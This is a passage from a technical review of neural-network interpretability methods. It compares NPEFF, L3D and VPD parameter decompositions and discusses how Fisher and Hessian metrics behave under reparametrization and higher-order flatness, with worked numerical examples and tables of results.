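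The table does not show a reliable difference between NPEFF and G-NPEFF. Across five random seeds, NPEFF's ratio ranged from 13.2 to 16.5 on SST2 and from 9.4 to 21.6 on CLINC150. On Yahoo Answers with GPT-2 Medium, NPEFF had the higher ratio, 34.4 against 30.6 for G-NPEFF. Changing the matrix produced different groups, but their effects were not clearly more or less specific.

Gradient clustering did worse than NPEFF on every task, although its result on CLINC150 was within the range of NPEFF's results across seeds. Matena and Raffel suggest that several mechanisms contribute to each gradient, so a cluster's average includes mechanisms other than the main one. Nearly all the clusters were prediction-tuned on the three tasks with fixed labels, and none was tuned only to the correct label. We would expect this from a method that assigns each example to exactly one group.

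The last row directly compares averaged and per-example matrices. The SVD directions are the eigenvectors of the average of ggᵀ, where g is a rescaled gradient. G-NPEFF uses the same gradients but fits each example separately, and its ratios were between 3 and 13 times as high. The researchers tested randomly selected directions, so many of the eigenvectors probably had close eigenvalues and were nearly arbitrary. The result is therefore better evidence against treating single eigenvectors as mechanisms than against using the whole leading subspace.

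Matena and Raffel also used the SST2 components to study why examples in a prompt help. The model classified 63.8% of the reviews correctly without examples in the prompt and 91.6% with six. They built a simple classifier from the components found without examples in the prompt. If at least 75% of a component's top examples share a correct label, the component votes for that label, with a weight set by its coefficient.

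The classifier was right on 88.7% of the reviews and agreed with the six-example prompt on 89.0%. The researchers conclude that the model already had much of the ability and that the prompt mainly adapted it to the task's format. We find this plausible, but the classifier may have used several thousand labeled reviews, far more than the six in the prompt. G-NPEFF did equally well, as we would expect on a task with two classes.

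### Reconstructing gradients between pairs of outputs

Chrisman and colleagues' local loss landscape decomposition (L3D) decomposes gradients instead of Fisher matrices. Each gradient is that of the divergence between the network's output on one input and a fixed reference, which is the network's output on another random input. The researchers also considered using a uniform output or the average output as the reference, but they preferred a random one because it preserves correlations between outputs that averaging might remove.

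The method uses one learned matrix to convert each gradient into a coefficient for every direction. It keeps the 10% of coefficients with the largest absolute values across a batch of examples, then reconstructs the gradients from them with a second learned matrix. The training loss is the length of the reconstruction error divided by the length of the original gradients. To save memory, Chrisman and colleagues restrict each direction to a low rank within each of the network's weight matrices.

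L3D adds vectors instead of rank-one matrices, so it can represent the gradient u₁ + u₂ exactly with the directions u₁ and u₂. NPEFF needs a separate component for this sum. However, a gradient for one pair of outputs describes only one change in the output, while the per-example Fisher covers all such changes.

### The output metric behind L3D

L3D does not use any of the four matrices, but its gradients imply an output metric. The following derivation is ours, not the paper's. Let z be the network's output for an input and z′ the reference output, and let the divergence be half the squared distance between them. The gradient with respect to the parameters is Jᵀ(z − z′). For a fixed input, the average outer product of this gradient with itself over random references is

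JᵀMJ, with M = Σ + (z − μ)(z − μ)ᵀ,

where μ is the mean of the network's outputs over the dataset and Σ is their covariance matrix.

This metric gives the most weight to output changes in directions where the network's outputs differ between inputs. An output that has the same value on every input gets no weight, so L3D would miss a mechanism whose only role is to keep that output constant. Chrisman and colleagues themselves ask whether a decomposition should include a circuit that is relevant to every output.

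The second part of M gives more weight to unusual outputs. Suppose a network copies its input features to its outputs, and each feature is active on 5% of inputs with a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Each output then has a mean of 0.025 and a variance of 0.016. On an input where only the first feature is active, with a value of 0.8, M gives the first output a weight of 0.617 and each of the others a weight of 0.017. A direction that changes the active output therefore counts about 37 times as much as one that changes an inactive output equally. This helps explain why L3D finds one direction per feature in such networks.

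For models that output probabilities, L3D uses the KL divergence between the prediction p and a reference prediction p′ from another input. If the divergence is KL(p′‖p), its gradient with respect to the logits is p − p′. The implied metric is then the average of (p − p′)(p − p′)ᵀ, which is the empirical Fisher's metric with p′ in place of the label.

This removes the low weight that the Fisher gives to confident predictions. For example, a classifier with one logit might assign the first class a probability of 0.999 on half of its inputs and 0.001 on the other half. On each input, half of the references have the opposite prediction, so L3D's average weight is about 0.5, compared with 0.001 for the Fisher. L3D may therefore be useful for studying what a network does reliably.

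### Results on toy and real models

Chrisman and colleagues first tested L3D on networks whose mechanisms they knew. The simplest was the five-feature network described earlier, on which L3D had an error of 19%. In a second network, each output was a weighted sum of ten input features, and five hidden units carried all the information. The network used overlapping sets of weights for different features, but L3D still found one direction per feature, with an error of 6.4%. The directions also gave estimates of the sums' coefficients, which correlated closely with the true values (r² = 0.92).

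In a third network, 30 features were active in six groups of five. L3D had eight directions, used one for each group and left two unused. Since each group had five features, the researchers expected to need rank-five directions, but rank-one directions reconstructed the gradients nearly as well.

The hardest toy network squared each of five inputs, using four hidden layers with GELU activations. L3D again found one direction per input, but the error was 32%. Chrisman and colleagues think the error was probably this high because they kept only 10% of the coefficients in every experiment. With five directions, that is half a direction per example on average, so the method could not represent every example. When they moved the weights along one direction, even fairly far, the corresponding output changed much more than the others.

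They then applied L3D to one attention block of a language model trained on children's stories and to one block of MobileNetV3-small, an image classifier. They used 100 directions for each.

| Model | Parameters decomposed | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-8M | one attention block | 40% |
| MobileNetV3-small | one convolutional block | 23% |

Many of the language model's directions seemed to correspond to simple text patterns. The top examples for one direction all ended in "Once upon", and those for another ended in "Thank", where the next word is nearly always "you". The image classifier's reconstruction error was lower, but its directions were harder to interpret, so a low error does not guarantee groups that people can understand. About 40% of the classifier's directions were never used.

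Chrisman and colleagues describe these results as primarily qualitative. They did little tuning and did not repeat the tests in which they changed the toy networks' weights. The patterns show that L3D can group similar examples in a real model, but not that its directions are mechanisms. Short phrases such as "Once upon" are also an easy test, because examples that end in the same words have similar activations and predictions.

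Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, point out that L3D reconstructs gradients, whereas ablation-based decomposition methods reconstruct the network's weights. L3D's directions therefore need not sum to the network's weights. They describe which weight changes affect similar examples, but not how much of the existing weights belongs to each mechanism.

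## Where a local metric fails: rescaled weights, higher-order flatness and removed components

Eigenvectors, NPEFF and L3D all get their directions from derivatives at one setting of the weights. These directions can differ between two sets of weights that compute the same function. The derivatives also miss effects that appear only at higher order, and they may not predict the effect of removing a whole mechanism. The Hessian, Gauss-Newton, Fisher and empirical Fisher matrices all have these problems.

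### The same function, ranked two ways

The earlier network z = a·b·x₁ + c·x₂ now has only the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), with c = 0. If a = b = 2, the logit is 4 on the first input and 0 on the second. Doubling a and halving b gives a = 4 and b = 1, and the network still computes the same function.

Let the path direction be (b, a, 0) scaled to length one, the direction in which the product ab rises fastest. Moving along it changes the logit on (1, 0) at a rate of √(a² + b²) per unit distance. The table gives the scores summed over the two inputs.

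| Weights | Path, plain Gauss-Newton | c, plain Gauss-Newton | Path, Fisher | c, Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 2, b = 2 | 8 | 1 | 0.141 | 0.25 |
| a = 4, b = 1 | 17 | 1 | 0.300 | 0.25 |

The path and c affect different inputs, so both are eigenvectors. The Fisher's leading eigenvector is c for the first setting and the path for the second, switching when a reaches about 3.6. The path ranks first in the plain matrix however the product is split, because a² + b² is at least 8 whenever ab = 4. But a change of units can reverse that order. For example, if the software stores c′ = c/10, a unit step in c′ scores 100.

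Matveev and colleagues show that rescaling ReLU units preserves the number of directions with a nonzero score but generally changes the eigenvalues and eigenvectors. The recovery rank they use can therefore differ between two weight settings that compute the same function.

### Which quantities survive a change of coordinates

*The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig, 2023) distinguishes symmetries from reparametrizations. A symmetry moves the weights to another point in the same space, as in the table, while a reparametrization describes the same point with different numbers. Weight normalization, for example, stores a weight vector as a length and a direction. The paper analyzes reparametrization and leaves symmetry to future work, but doubling a and halving b counts as both, because the formula for z looks the same in the new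 coordinates.

Let K be the matrix of derivatives of the new coordinates with respect to the old ones. A small step d becomes Kd and the Jacobian J becomes JK⁻¹, so their product, the change in the logits, is still Jd. The output metric M depends only on the outputs and labels, so (Jd)ᵀM(Jd) is also unchanged. This holds at every point for plain Gauss-Newton, the Fisher and EF.

When the coordinates change, the Hessian gains an extra term, the loss gradient multiplied by the second derivatives of the old coordinates with respect to the new ones. This term is zero where the gradient is zero or the change is linear, as in rescaling. Otherwise it can create or remove curvature. Suppose both inputs have label 1 and a = b = 2. The Hessian of the cross-entropy loss then gives the rescaling direction, (1, −1, 0)/√2, a score of 0.018. In the coordinates ab, a/b and c, the logit is linear, so the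 residual term R is zero and a step in a/b scores zero. Kristiadi and colleagues make the Hessian consistent across coordinates away from a minimum by subtracting a correction built from the gradient and an explicit metric on the weights.

Eigenvectors are less robust than scores to a change of coordinates. The leading eigenvector is the direction d with the highest score per unit of squared length, dᵀAd/dᵀd. A change of coordinates preserves the score dᵀAd if the matrix A transforms consistently, but only special changes, such as rotations, also preserve the squared length dᵀd. Directions with a score of zero are an exception, because their ratio stays zero whatever their length.

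### Possible remedies

One remedy is to write the length as dᵀGd and transform G along with the other quantities when the coordinates change. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that at a minimum the eigenvalues, trace and determinant of G⁻¹H are then the same in all coordinates, even if G began as the identity. In the example, if G is the identity at a = b = 2, its first two diagonal entries become 1/4 and 4 in the coordinates 2a and b/2, and the path's Fisher score per unit length is still 0.141.

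This makes two descriptions of one network agree, but it does not determine in which description G should be the identity. Someone who received the network with a = 4 and b = 1 would naturally use the identity for that description and rank the path first.

Using the Fisher itself as G would remove the arbitrary choice, but every direction with a nonzero Fisher score would then score 1, so the scores could no longer rank those directions. Kristiadi and colleagues also point out that the Fisher of an overparametrized network is singular, so it is not a valid metric. The usual fix is to add a multiple of the identity, which makes the metric depend on raw weight distance again.

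A convention can also fix the scale, for example by requiring a = b. An L2 penalty, which adds a multiple of the squared weights to the training loss, favours this balance. *Informative Fisher Modes in Neural Networks* shows that the penalty also gives function-preserving directions positive curvature in the Hessian of the penalized loss, while their Fisher score stays at zero. With a penalty of (β/2)(a² + b² + c²), the rescaling direction has a Hessian score of 2β at a minimum where a and b are nonzero. A researcher using this Hessian could mistake the curvature for a learned feature.

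Measuring a change in proportion to the existing weight avoids the rescaling problem. Setting a to zero is a step of length a, and its Fisher score is 0.0177a²b², which is 0.283 for both settings in the table. More generally, if a mechanism is a piece of the weights, it rescales with them, so the score of removing it stays the same. However, removing a mechanism is not a small step, so the score may predict the result badly.

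### Flatness that the second order cannot show

A direction can have a small quadratic score and still affect the output when the step is larger. Bushnaq and colleagues gave a one-parameter example in 2024, the loss

L(w) = q²w² + w⁴,

where q is much smaller than 1. (They write c for q.) The Hessian at w = 0 is 2q², whether or not the quartic term is there.

Singular learning theory uses the volume V(ε) of the region of weight space where the loss is within ε of its minimum. The learning coefficient at loss scale ε is

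λ(ε) = ε · d log V / dε,

which measures how quickly this volume shrinks as ε falls. The standard theory takes the limit as ε goes to zero. Bushnaq and colleagues keep ε finite, use the behavioural loss, and define the effective parameter count as 2λ(ε).

If some parameters have no effect and the loss is quadratic in the rest, the effective count, 2λ, is the number of parameters that matter, which is also the rank of the Hessian. The Bayesian information criterion compares models by their fit and number of parameters. Watanabe showed that 2λ should replace the number of parameters in this criterion when different weights give the same function.

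In the example, V is the length of an interval. When ε is large, the quartic term dominates, the interval runs from about −ε^(1/4) to ε^(1/4), and λ is 1/4. When ε is small, the quadratic term dominates, the interval runs from about −√ε/q to √ε/q, and λ is 1/2. The two terms are equal at w = q, so the crossover is at ε around q⁴. The paper gives the crossover as q^(1/4), which for q = 0.01 would be 0.32 instead of 0.00000001. The table gives exact values for q = 0.01.

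| Loss scale ε | Effective parameter count |
|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.50 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.72 |
| 10⁻¹² | 1.00 |

The same weight can count as half a parameter or a whole one, depending on how large a change in loss the researcher treats as noise. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest choosing this threshold, ε, to suit the question, for example by using the variation between networks trained from different random seeds.

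The rank of the Hessian can also give the wrong effective number of parameters where sets of equivalent weights cross. Suppose a = b = 0 in the network above, so that the path is absent. The logit on (1, 0) stays at zero if only one of the weights changes, so the equivalent weights form two lines that cross at a = b = 0. The Jacobian on this input is zero there, so plain Gauss-Newton, the Fisher and EF give every change in a and b a score of zero, but raising both weights to 0.5 changes the logit by 0.25. The limiting learning coefficient for squared distance is 1/2 at this point, which corresponds to one effective parameter, while the rank is zero.

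In the limit of small ε, the learning coefficient does not depend on the choice of smooth coordinates, because a change of coordinates scales small volumes only by a bounded factor. The objection about rescaled weights therefore does not apply to it. But the coefficient is one number for a region of weight space, so it gives no information about directions or about which weights belong together.

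### Recovering the order of a flat direction

In *Dead Directions*, Shirodkar (2026) tries to use the Fisher to study single directions. A direction is dead if its Fisher score falls to zero as the weights approach a setting that fits the data distribution exactly. If the KL divergence grows as t²ᵏ at distance t from that setting along the direction, the score shrinks as t²⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ and the direction contributes 1/(2k) to the learning coefficient.

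For example, let the output be w² and the model be Gaussian with variance 1. The KL divergence from the model at w = 0 is w⁴/2, and the Fisher score is 4w². Halving w divides the score by four, which gives k = 2 and a contribution of 1/4. An ordinary quadratic direction has k = 1, and its score stays constant as w shrinks. We can therefore find the order from how fast the score changes as w approaches 0, but not from a single Fisher matrix.

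Shirodkar averages over the data distribution instead of the model's own predictions, so this matrix is strictly an empirical Fisher with unlimited data. It equals the Fisher when the model fits the data distribution exactly.

The usual alternative to the rate method estimates the learning coefficient by randomly sampling weights near the trained ones. According to Shirodkar, sampling still works at complicated crossings where the rate method does not apply, but it returns only an aggregate number. The rate predictions do not carry over directly to networks trained with Adam, the standard optimizer. The numerical test of the link to the learning coefficient covers only three controlled families of models, which is not enough to show that the method would find useful groups in a language model.

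### Following a curved flat set

Some directions look quartic only because the step is straight. In the earlier two-weight network, with both weights and the input equal to 1, raising w₁ by s and lowering w₂ by s gives a behavioural loss of s⁴/2. This step is tangent to a curve along which the loss is exactly zero. The effective parameter count near these weights is one, from the quadratic direction alone. Counting the tangent as a quartic direction would wrongly give one and a half.

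*Calibrating your confidence* (2026) treats such curved sets as the basic objects. It puts two weight settings in the same set if a smooth path connects them and every network on the path makes identical predictions on the data. These sets divide the whole weight space, and one can regard each set as a single point.

This would remove every function-preserving freedom, but it may remove too much for someone studying mechanisms. In *Traversing the Solution Space of Neural Networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) moved away from trained networks along nearly flat sets and found that the internal computation could change as they did so.

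Their method takes a small step within the directions whose eigenvalues are close to zero, then restores the original outputs by gradient descent on the behavioural loss. At the starting point, the matrix is plain Gauss-Newton. When restoration no longer brings the loss below a threshold, the method recomputes the eigenvectors at the current weights, which keeps the local metric useful.

Recurrent networks with 64 hidden units learned to remember three binary values. They stored the eight possible memories as eight fixed points, states that stay the same when the input is off. After an undirected walk, the fixed points had disappeared, and the network's state instead kept moving within one of eight regions. All 131 networks compared, taken from training and from these walks, had accuracy above 99.9%.

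These networks differ on some inputs. Some of the altered ones lost their memories over longer periods without input, or recovered less well from disturbances. Still, two networks on one nearly flat path can use different mechanisms on the data that defines the loss. Parameter groups then describe a particular setting of the weights, and a method invariant to every function-preserving change could not distinguish the two networks.

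### Removing a component is a large step

Setting a mechanism's weights to zero usually moves them too far for a quadratic approximation to be accurate. With a = b = 2, removing both weights lowers the logit on (1, 0) from 4 to 0, so half the squared distance is 8. The plain matrix predicts 32 because it adds the effects of removing a and removing b, even though removing either one eliminates the path.

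Half the Fisher score predicts a KL divergence of 0.565, close to the true value of 0.603, but only because two errors nearly cancel. The linear approximation gives twice the true logit change of 4, which raises the estimate, while the Fisher's low weight for a confident prediction lowers it. With the correct logit change, half the Fisher score would be 0.141.

Matveev and colleagues compared the quadratic prediction with the true behavioural loss for five student networks, using one random seed. The prediction was too high when they kept only a few eigenvectors, and so removed most of the weight vector. It was of the right order of magnitude near the recovery rank. In students wider than the teacher, it was too low when they kept many eigenvectors.

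### How VPD finds removable components

Ablation-based parameter decomposition measures the effects of large steps directly by running the network with components partly or fully removed. In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues used one such method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), on their 67-million-parameter model.

VPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one subcomponents of the form uvᵀ, like K-FAC components, plus a remainder. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns. A second network looks at the activations and predicts a causal importance between 0 and 1 for every subcomponent at every token. The method may then multiply a subcomponent by any number between its importance and 1. An importance of 1 protects it completely, and an importance of 0 allows anything up to full removal. Training minimizes a weighted sum of five terms:

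- the KL divergence from the original output when the multipliers are random;
- the same divergence when an adversary chooses the multipliers to make it as large as possible;
- the total causal importance, so that few subcomponents count on any one token;
- a penalty that grows slightly faster than a subcomponent's frequency of use, which encourages the method to split a subcomponent that does two unrelated jobs;
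- the squared size of the remainder.

The first two terms require that the unimportant subcomponents be removable in any combination. Without this requirement, one could invent a separate component for each training example that only reproduces the output on that example. Each component would work perfectly with all the others off but fail with some of them partly on. Together they would form a lookup table unrelated to the network's algorithm.

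An unlimited adversary would be too strict a test, because many inactive circuits may each add a little noise that normally averages out, and the adversary could remove only those whose noise has one sign. When Bushnaq and colleagues evaluate a decomposition, they therefore make the adversary use the same multipliers for every sequence in a batch, so that the test responds more to systematic faults than to chance noise in single examples.

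### Results and costs

They split 24 weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 remained in use. Each token needed an average of 205 of these 9,972, or about 2%. The next table shows the cross-entropy loss of the decomposed model without the remainder. The last column gives the share of its training that the original model had completed when it reached the same loss.

| Version of the model | Loss | Share of original training (%) |
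|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100 |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4 |
| Unimportant ones reduced at random | 2.84 | 26.9 |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8 |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0 |

The version with only the important subcomponents performs like a model about an eighth of the way through its training, even though the increases in loss look small. The decomposition leaves out a good deal of what the network learned late in training.

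The remaining subcomponents seem to have real functions. One pair in the second attention layer directs attention to the preceding tokens across several heads. Removing the query half of the pair sharply reduced this attention, while removing most other query subcomponents had little effect. Increasing the number of available subcomponents eightfold did not increase the number in use, which is evidence that VPD does not simply split mechanisms into as many subcomponents as are available.

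Its resistance to the adversary is limited. The KL divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search, 3.8 after 80 and 40.2 after 320, so removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents ruins the output. Bushnaq and colleagues do not want complete robustness, for the reason above, but they say they cannot yet tell how much is enough.

The method also takes a lot of compute. Based on the dimensions listed in the paper, the network that predicts causal importance has roughly 540 million parameters, about eight times as many as the model it helps to explain.

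Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, reduce the computation needed by decomposing only what the model uses on chosen inputs. For the web-styling language CSS, this took about 7% as much computation as the full decomposition and produced 1,638 subcomponents. In a larger model, they swapped the output directions of a few subcomponents specific to two lines of Python code. The model then swapped the endings of those lines, while its other predictions hardly changed. Training does not optimize for such swaps, so this is strong evidence that these subcomponents matter in the way the decomposition implies.

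They also report that full decompositions from different random seeds agree only partly. The average cosine similarity between best-matching subcomponents was 0.48 for output directions and 0.51 for input directions. If a network performs a task with several redundant mechanisms, the decomposition might keep one and lose the others, because one is enough to reproduce the output.

### The choice of output measure remains

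VPD largely avoids the problem of rescaled weights. Its subcomponents rescale along with the matrices, so rescaling does not change the outputs after a removal. Only the penalty on the remainder uses raw weight distance. However, VPD assumes that zero is the right value for a removed weight.

Testing a removal still requires a measure of how far the output has moved. In their general description, Bushnaq and colleagues allow any suitable divergence, such as KL or mean squared error, and they use KL for the language model. For small removals, KL reduces to the Fisher and mean squared error to plain Gauss-Newton. The two still differ for large removals, because KL gives less weight to changes that leave the model confident. For example, removing one component might lower the logit of a two-class model from 8 to 4, and removing another might lower it from 4 to 0. Half the squared distance is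 8 in both cases, but the KL divergence is 0.016 in the first and 0.603 in the second.

For large steps, the order of the two predictions in the KL divergence also matters, though it makes no difference to the Fisher. For the drop from 4 to 0, the divergence is 0.603 from the original prediction to the changed one and 1.325 in the reverse direction.

The weights on VPD's five training terms play a similar role to the loss scale ε, because they set how much the output can change in exchange for using fewer subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues propose replacing the nearly binary importances with a sliding cutoff for each subcomponent, so that one decomposition could give either a short, rough account of an input or a longer, more accurate one.
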